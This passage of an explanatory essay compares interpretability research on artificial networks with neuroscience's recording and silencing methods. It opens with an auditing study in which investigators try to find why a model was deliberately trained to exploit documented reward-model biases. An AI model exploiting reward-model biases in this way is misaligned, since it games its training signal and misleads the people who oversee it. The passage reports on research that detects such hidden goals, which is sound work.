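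Earlier automated investigators could find the cause using an SAE, but only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for texts that revealed the cause. They repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, and trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text without those documents. To succeed, an investigator had to establish that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list the odd habits.

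The results depended on what else the investigator could use:

- Without access to training data, investigators with the NLA could find the cause. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools.
- With all the training data available to search, the NLA raised the success rate further.
- With only the early training texts to search, investigators did well without the NLA, and it gave no benefit. They searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

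SAEs didn't reliably help under any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. NLAs did identify that idea, often at the token that marks the start of the model's reply, but they didn't help investigators find significantly more habits.

The NLA might have been repeating what its own weights contained instead of reading the activation, since it began as a copy of the flawed model, which was trained on the invented study. A result from a different layer suggests that this is not the full explanation. An NLA that started from the same weights but was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases and did not mention reward models. The source of the description matters little to an investigator who only wants a lead and confirms it with further tests, but it matters a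 great deal to anyone who cites the description as evidence of what the model was computing on a particular run.

The grading may also have favoured the NLA. Another language model graded the reports, and the researchers had extended its instructions to give credit for evidence from inside the model being studied. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand to check the grader, and the team finalised the instructions before grading all the runs.

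The exercise covers only one flaw, which was unusually easy to put into words because the model's training data included a paper that described it. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may not be described anywhere in the data. Researchers could make the test harder by planting a flaw using only examples of the behaviour.

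## What measuring and manipulating a brain does to it

Neuroscientists can't reload a brain that an experiment has damaged, as researchers can with an artificial network. The methods that show a brain in the most detail intrude on it or destroy it. Silencing one part also tends to disturb others, so it is hard to tell what the silenced part normally does.

### Recording a brain

Most of the figures in the first three rows below come from *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022), a review of ways to record living brains.

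| Method | What it records | Finest detail | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI, from outside the skull | Changes in the blood that follow neural activity | Groups of neurons, 10 to 20 times slower than the electrical activity | No tissue, though the subject has to lie still |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical pulses (spikes) of up to about 10,000 neurons | Single neurons, to within a millisecond | The tissue that the probe pierces |
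| Two-photon microscopy | Light from calcium-sensitive molecules inside neurons | Single neurons, usually at up to 60 images a second | The neurons that carry the molecules, and often the skull and the animal's freedom to move |
| Electron microscopy | Wiring | Single connections between neurons, but no activity | Everything, because it needs dead tissue |

Functional MRI, the scan Bennett and colleagues gave the dead salmon, is safe enough for healthy volunteers but can't separate one neuron from its neighbours. Electrodes can, and the newest have several thousand recording sites. But they are stiffer than the brain, so the two rub against each other when the animal moves.

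Two-photon microscopy records neurons without a probe in the tissue. Researchers usually give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), researchers fixed a mouse's head in place above a treadmill and showed it videos. They recorded about 76,000 neurons in a block of brain measuring 1.2 by 1.1 by 0.5 millimetres. This took 14 separate scans, so the recording never shows the whole block at once.

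Researchers then imaged the same mouse's brain with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes the resulting map, which contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. By then, researchers could no longer record the activity of neurons that looked interesting on the map.

Complete maps exist only for much smaller brains. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of the 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for that map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026 (announced in WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*).

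### Silencing part of a brain

To find out what a region does, neuroscientists silence it and watch the animal's behaviour. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, compare the main methods:

- A lesion destroys the region permanently. It can also cut nerve fibres that merely pass through, and connected regions may degenerate.
- A drug such as muscimol, which activates the receptors for one of the brain's own inhibitory chemicals, takes effect within minutes and can last for days. It diffuses into neighbouring tissue.
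- A cooling probe reduces firing within several minutes, and the neurons can take up to an hour to recover. Chilled blood may carry the cold to other regions.
- Optogenetics uses light. Researchers first make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off within milliseconds. The light can also heat the tissue.

With any of these methods, silencing too little tissue may leave enough of the region working to support the behaviour, while silencing too much affects neighbouring tissue. Better aim solves only part of this problem, because neurons in the cortex keep one another active, and silencing some deprives others of input they depend on.

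Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, measured how far this effect reaches. They tested eight ways of silencing the cortex of awake mice with light, either by shutting down excitatory neurons directly or by activating the inhibitory neurons around them. The light spread 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres sideways, but the silencing generally spread a millimetre or more, in a brain about 10 millimetres long. Neurons two millimetres away fell silent about 10 milliseconds later than those at the centre, as one would expect if the silencing spread through the network.

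Li and colleagues compared the methods at the setting where each removed 90% of the activity at the centre, and measured the distance at which the effect had fallen by half. That distance was more than a millimetre for most methods and 0.8 millimetres for the most sensitive light-gated channel. The shortest, about half a millimetre, came from injecting a virus so that only inhibitory neurons in a small patch responded to light. Even then, the silencing reached several hundred micrometres beyond the neurons the light had activated.

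Stimulating neurons can also make them less active. Li and colleagues shone weak light on inhibitory neurons that it should have excited, and those neurons fired less. A small model shows how this can happen. Let E be the activity of the excitatory neurons and I that of the inhibitory ones, with

E = 1.5E − I + 10

I = E + light

Without light, both settle at 20. With a light input of 2, E settles at 16 and I at 18. The inhibitory neurons gain 2 from the light but lose 4 from the excitatory neurons that drive them, a net drop of 2. Someone who recorded only the inhibitory neurons might conclude that the light had suppressed them directly.

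Silenced neurons fire more than usual for several hundred milliseconds after the light is turned off. In Li and colleagues' recordings, this rebound firing was about 10% above normal after half a second of silencing and more than 30% above normal after four seconds.

### When silencing some neurons excites others

Silencing a patch of cortex doesn't always make the neurons around it quieter. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to suppress excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys while the animals tried to detect faint striped patterns. Firing at the light source fell by about a quarter on average. About 300 micrometres away, the researchers found 214 single neurons or small groups whose responses changed.

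| Response to the pattern when the nearby patch was suppressed | Share of affected recordings |
|---|---|
| Weaker at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Stronger for faint patterns, weaker for bold ones | 28.5% |
| Weaker for faint patterns, stronger for bold ones | 20.1% |
| Stronger at all contrasts | 8.9% |

Stray light is unlikely to explain the suppression of cells further from the source. Cells near the source took about 31 milliseconds to quieten, while the suppressed cells further away took 93. The distant cells' activity also didn't change when the screen was blank, although light falling directly on them should have suppressed them then too.

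The monkeys' performance suffered consistently only when activity fell in both the target area and the distant one. When the distant cells gave mixed responses, the effects on behaviour were mixed too. An experimenter who recorded only from the target might see no reliable impairment and wrongly conclude that the silenced cells didn't matter.

Manipulating one brain area can also change activity in the opposite hemisphere. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* (2021) reports that when researchers injected muscimol into a monkey's motor cortex, activity in a neighbouring movement area changed in both hemispheres as soon as the monkey's grasp began to fail.

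### Instructive and permissive regions

If an animal stops performing a skill when a brain region is silenced, that result alone doesn't show what the region contributes. Neuroscientists call the region instructive if it supplies information or computation that the skill needs, and permissive if it only supplies background activity that keeps another region working.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that briefly silencing a permissive region can make it look instructive. They trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted their timing and paw movements. Yet rats from an earlier study could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days after losing a much larger part of the motor cortex. One of the five injected rats later had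 such a lesion too, and performed normally when tested 10 days afterwards.

They found the same contradiction in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. An area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. After the researchers injected muscimol into Nif, five birds sang something like the babbling of a young bird. The researchers destroyed Nif in five other birds, which sang almost normally when they first sang again two days later. These birds hadn't practised in between, so relearning can't explain the recovery.

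To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was back to normal.

Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons adjusted to the missing input. Suppose each neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and gets 7 from the previous neuron in a chain and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, the input is only 7 and the song breaks off. If the neurons then lower their thresholds to 6, the chain runs again, with no new information about the song. A simulation based on this idea predicted that songs would at first run slower and end early more often, and both happened in the birds. Other mechanisms could also have contributed. Artificial networks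 compensate for ablations too, but within a single run and with fixed weights, whereas the birds' recovery took days and probably involved changes in the neurons themselves.

*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth wasn't surprised that brief and permanent silencing had different effects. He thinks the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

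Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that the damaged region was merely permissive, because another region may have taken over. *Methods matter* (2018) gives the example of saccades, rapid eye movements that either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can trigger. Destroying one of these regions causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Similarly, removing one of two equal numbers doesn't change their maximum.

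### Brief and sustained silencing in the same animals

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. The results from lesions alone were unclear. Seven mice became much worse at the task, then recovered substantially but not fully over about a week. These mice had also lost many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye, and that loss might have caused the lasting deficit.

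The researchers therefore silenced V1 with light in 13 other mice, in three stages:

1. For six days the light came on for about a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. For the next six full days it stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. By the first of these days, the mice had recovered much of their sensitivity.
3. The light then came on for only a third of the trials again. The mice were impaired on those trials from the first day.

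If V1 had been only permissive, and the regions it supports had adjusted to losing its input, briefly silencing V1 in the third stage should no longer have impaired performance. The impairment returned, which suggests that the mice normally rely on V1 and had used some other source of information while it was unavailable.

In the second stage, the mice's success in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This suggests that the adjustment did not wear off between sessions, when V1 was active again. If it had, the mice should have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

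This is good evidence that V1 is instructive for the task, but weaker evidence that another region took over. In recordings from three mice, 40 minutes of continuous light removed about 76% of V1's activity. The mice might have learned to respond to the weak signal that remained while the light was always on, then gone back to waiting for a strong one when normal trials returned. A backup region is plausible because mice also recovered after lesions, which left them no signal on that side to use.

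The brain can adapt even to brief silencing. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) suppressed small groups of motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys judging which way dots moved. This biased the monkeys' choices, but the bias faded over tens of minutes within each session, as if later stages of processing had come to rely less on those neurons.

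An animal's behaviour can recover without its brain returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a song area of the zebra finch brain. The song was disrupted for about two months and then returned precisely, although the neural activity behind it had only partly returned to its earlier pattern.

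### How neuroscientists guard against these errors

Some precautions make the manipulation gentler or more precise. Researchers can reduce the rebound by dimming the light gradually, as Fetsch and colleagues did over 140 milliseconds in most of their sessions. Li and colleagues also suggest silencing many points around a region and measuring how each affects behaviour. Because researchers know roughly how far the silencing spreads, they can then infer from this blurred map which region matters.

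Control experiments test whether something other than the intended manipulation caused an effect. Quintana and colleagues shone the same light on mice without the light-sensitive protein, and it didn't affect their performance. In other mice, they removed a touch area instead of V1 to see how much of the deficit came from surgery alone. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song stayed normal. This showed that leakage into HVC didn't explain the effect of injecting the drug into Nif.

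The task needs controls too, because an animal may solve it in an unintended way. Slonina and colleagues describe tests in which animals have to tell rising tones from falling ones. If the two kinds start at different frequencies, an animal can succeed by listening only to the start, and silencing the auditory cortex then does little harm to its performance. Rewards pose a harder problem. If the experimenter rewards correct answers while a region is silent, the animal may learn to manage without that region. If the experimenter withholds rewards or gives them at random, an animal that can feel the cooling or see the laser may notice and behave differently on those trials. Li and colleagues flashed a decoy light on every trial to hide the laser light.

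The most direct safeguard is to record from connected regions during the manipulation. Without their recordings from HVC, Otchy and colleagues could only have guessed why the song failed. But Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) note that most optogenetic studies of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, don't record neural activity during the manipulation, and that those that do often record only where the light falls.

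## The comparison with neuroscience and its critics

Better instruments may eventually solve many of the problems that neuroscientists face when they record and silence neurons. In 1932 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested a limit that no instrument could overcome, because examining a living thing completely would kill it. Artificial networks have no such limit, and studying them avoids most of the practical difficulties of working with brains. How much that helps is disputed.

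### Bohr's argument

Bohr proposed that biologists accept life as a basic fact, just as physicists had accepted that an atom's energy changes only in indivisible steps. Physicists did so because, under the older laws, an electron circling a nucleus would constantly lose energy and fall in, so atoms couldn't last. In a passage reproduced in Science-Education-Research's *life is like the quantum of action*, Bohr says that the way organisms preserve and reproduce themselves and the subdivision that a physical analysis needs exclude each other.

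To find the position of every atom in a mouse, for example, a physicist would have to interfere with it so strongly that it died, and would end up describing a dead mouse. In a 1955 lecture included in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr still expected any atomically exact description of an organism to be "incompatible with the display of life". His argument didn't involve a special life force. In *Light and Life* (1933), the printed version of his 1932 lecture, Bohr also warned readers against thinking that atoms resemble living things more than ordinary objects do.

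The idea intrigued Max Delbrück, a young physicist who had spent six months in Bohr's laboratory. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* describes how Delbrück moved to the United States in 1937 and switched to biology. But the discoveries that followed did not run into Bohr's limit. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray images of DNA extracted from cells. Each of its two strands determines the other, which suggested how a cell copies its genes. Biologists did not have to track the atoms of a living cell to learn this. Because the cells were alike, they could take DNA from some, watch others reproduce, and combine the results.

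Greenspan writes in *Fascinating Bohr* that scientists generally dismiss Bohr's thesis, but also describes a weaker version that Delbrück defended. A researcher usually needs a pure sample to determine a molecule's structure but the full mixture of a living cell to see what the molecule does, so one sample can't serve both purposes. Similarly, neuroscientists can no longer record from a mouse's brain once they have mapped it with an electron microscope. But a researcher can read both the wiring and the activity of the same artificial network as often as necessary.

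Bohr's argument relied on quantum uncertainty, which has no counterpart in a program's recorded values. The uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum, multiplied together, can never be less than a fixed number:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

If an electron's position is uncertain by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. Bohr explains that an instrument has to exchange momentum with an object to locate it, and that locating it within a smaller region requires a larger exchange.

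No such rule links two activations in a neural network, and a researcher can read both exactly. A computer treats any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, so a small disturbance doesn't change the value. In ordinary computer memory, reading a bit drains the charge that stores it, but the chip then writes the same bit back. Bohr's account of measurement allows for this. Physicists learn about a particle from a mark large enough for quantum effects not to matter, such as a spot on a photographic plate, which anyone can look at without changing it. A researcher can read a stored activation in the same way.

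Bohr also compared quantum measurement with introspection, since people who try to analyse an emotion hardly feel it any longer. Introspection is more like asking a chatbot about its own state than recording its activations.

### Neuroscience methods on a microchip

Researchers might have access to a system and still not understand it. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik wrote an essay asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. They would have a long list of important parts, but might still not know how a radio works.

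Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, an Atari games console. Other engineers had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, were connected. The simulation built from this work gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

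Because people designed this chip, engineers know how to explain it well. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and might then add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this explanation.

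Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of a microprocessor. They then damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
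| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

A neuroscientist who found that damage to a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording consider this conclusion badly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 to the next column when the chip adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame, damaging the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong.

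They also tried several methods that involve no damage. For some of these, they counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | There is physically only one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
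| Look for transistors that switch together | Most pairs are nearly independent, but larger groups are not | The interactions are simple, although the statistics look like a brain's |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which stores results | The accumulator also affects the registers, but the test missed this in Pitfall |
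| Summarise all 3,510 transistors with six signals | Some match the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

Several of these results are true, and the wiring map made the simulation possible. But none of the methods came close to the engineers' explanation, even with unlimited data and the freedom to run any experiment. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone won't lead neuroscientists to understand the brain, but not that a chip is impossible to understand. They could have found the chip's adders, for instance, if they had looked for them from the start.

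### Objections to the microchip study

Games are a poor choice of behaviour to study because even starting one uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They agree that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and they simulated only the start of each game because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play. They reply that neuroscientists can't isolate one function of a brain either. That is a reasonable defence of the study as a warning to neuroscientists, but it applies less to language models, because a researcher can compare two prompts that differ only in the landmark mentioned, which leaves most of the model's other computation unchanged.

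A processor is also very unlike a brain. A neuron typically has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, brains do far more in parallel, and they can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer parts, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

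This reply isn't entirely convincing, because a system can be simpler overall and still be harder for a particular method. About 44% of the chip's transistors are individually essential to all three games. Removing one of these stops every game, which reveals little about what that transistor does, whereas a smaller loss in one skill can be informative. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore prefers to test the methods on artificial networks. Like the brain, these combine weighted inputs from many units in parallel, and they learn their tasks instead of following an engineer's design. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing the answer beforehand, since researchers who know it may unknowingly steer the analysis towards it. They would instead check each explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment.

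A third criticism concerns the standard of success. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing the whole graphics chip might reveal roughly what it does, but they don't count knowing where a function is located as understanding. Such knowledge is worth more by Lazebnik's test of whether someone can fix a broken radio. A repairer who knows which part draws the picture can replace it without being able to explain how it works.

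### Whether access was the main obstacle

On the most optimistic view, full access to artificial networks removes neuroscience's main obstacle. Chris Olah's note comparing the two fields lists many of the advantages, and Lindsay explains why they matter in practice. A neuroscientist often can't do the experiment that would best test an explanation, while someone studying an artificial network can usually do it at once and revise the explanation if it fails. Neuroscientists can also attribute a confusing result to a region they didn't record, a common excuse that isn't available for artificial networks because everything in them can be recorded.

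Even the people who describe these advantages don't think they are enough. Lindsay concludes that recording was never the only bottleneck. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls access to language models unparalleled, but says the field has many intriguing results and little agreement on an overall framework.

Another view is that the tools and concepts were always the larger problem. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagine that neuroscientists can measure all the connections, activity and learning in a brain circuit. They point out that artificial networks already allow this, yet nobody had a meaningful understanding of them. They borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's test that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving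 them. By this test, we don't understand a brain if we can predict what it will do only by simulating all of it. The same goes for a language model that we can predict only by running it.

*Trading places*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, takes a similar view of more recent work. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict brain activity, while interpretability researchers now look for causes, and each field has borrowed the other's methods. The essay illustrates the difference between prediction and causal explanation with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. A program might use headaches to predict which patients will improve, but the prediction would stop working if doctors treated the headaches. A causal explanation has to keep working after such a change, and finding one requires experiments on the parts of the system.

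The essay's author doubts that neuroscience's methods are good enough for this in either field, partly because finding circuits can take too much computation in the worst case and interventions can point to the wrong neurons. A summary that works on the training data can also fail on new data. The author asked eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation in their field, and whether mapping circuits adequately explains artificial networks or brains.

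These results rule out a general guarantee of success, but methods can still succeed in particular cases. Researchers found the algorithm for modular addition, where they had full access to the network and a mathematical idea that fitted the problem. Full access alone wouldn't have led them to look for waves in the weights. This supports the view that concepts matter most, but it also shows that an old tool, the Fourier transform, can work well on a network when someone knows where to apply it.

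### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that researchers may be trying to explain the wrong thing. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand that code. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody can summarise. Lillicrap and Kording therefore look for understanding in the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces).

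Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognising objects also takes a lot of specific knowledge. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle. At the time, researchers couldn't easily reduce a network for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the reduced networks weren't readable.

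Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain is harder to summarize this way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and affected by everything since birth. They suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work, rather than how it works. The Transmitter reports that Lindsay, Yoshua Bengio and many others argued in 2019 for explaining brain function through architecture and learning algorithms rather than fine biological detail.

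Some networks do become simpler during training. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a network's internal complexity usually falls during grokking, the sudden improvement seen in the modular addition network. But the best-understood cases involve tasks with a simple rule, for which Lillicrap and Kording would also expect a short explanation.

Their approach is more useful for building networks than for finding out why a particular model did something. The same code could train one model on ordinary text and another on text that also describes an invented study of biased reward models, as in the auditing exercise. Investigators couldn't tell from the code which model had learned to exploit those biases. Searching the training data worked in that exercise, but it may miss a flaw that arises by accident, so investigators also have to study the trained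 model.

### What each difference from a brain changes

The simulated chip had all the main advantages of an artificial network as a research subject. Its records were exact, it was easy to copy, each run was repeatable, and it did not repair itself after damage. The neuroscience methods still failed, so these advantages can't guarantee an explanation, although they do remove specific problems.

Exact records remove the problem of missing neurons. Gao and Ganguli estimated in 2015 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, scientists would need more than a century before they could record every neuron in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. Until then, an unrecorded region might drive two recorded ones and make it look as if one caused the other. In an artificial network, a researcher can check every region. But a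 complete record of activity still doesn't show what each part is for, as with the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness. Lindsay describes studies of artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity, or how specifically it responds to one kind of input, mattered much less than neuroscientists had assumed. Strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

Copying a network removes Delbrück's conflict between studying structure and studying function. It also removes the need for a comparison group. A neuroscientist who destroys part of a rat's brain has to compare the rat with other rats or with its own earlier behaviour, but a researcher can compare two copies of a network that differ only in the part removed.

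However, testing identical copies of a model doesn't show whether a finding is general, just as testing one mouse a thousand times wouldn't. The next model may do the same task differently, as networks trained on modular addition sometimes did. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that findings should transfer between chips, as neuroscientists expect them to transfer between animals. Neuroscientists also have more time to build on earlier findings, because mice change very little over a scientist's career while AI companies replace their models within months.

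A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so neuroscientists often average many trials. If the noise in one trial is as large as the effect, averaging 100 independent trials reduces the noise to a tenth of the effect. A network with fixed hardware and a fixed order of operations does not have this noise between trials, so two runs, one with an ablation and one without, are enough to measure the ablation's effect on one prompt exactly.

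Gao and Ganguli have a formula that helps to show what repeatability leaves unsolved. Suppose a circuit's activity varies along K independent directions, and a scientist records M neurons while presenting P different stimuli once each. To recover the pattern reliably, the scientist needs roughly

M > K, P > K and SNR · √(MP) > K

where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If K is 20 and SNR is 0.5, then MP has to exceed 1,600, so 41 neurons and 41 stimuli would be enough. Without noise, the third condition always holds, and 21 of each would do. But the scientist still needs more than K different stimuli, because repeating one of them adds nothing new. In the same way, an exact result for one prompt doesn't show what a language model will do with another.

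An artificial network does not heal after an ablation, so researchers avoid the slow changes that complicate lesion studies, such as the recovery of the zebra finches' song. They can measure the effects for a week, then restore the missing part and get the original network back. They therefore do not have to choose between a brief disturbance and permanent damage.

Later layers can still compensate within the same run, though, and the altered activations may put the network into a state it never reaches without intervention. Ablation would be hard to interpret even without any compensation. The chip could not adapt, yet damaging it still wrongly suggested that it had a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. A network's weights also stay fixed only while it isn't being trained. If engineers remove a part and continue training, the other parts can take over its work, as they might in an injured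 brain.
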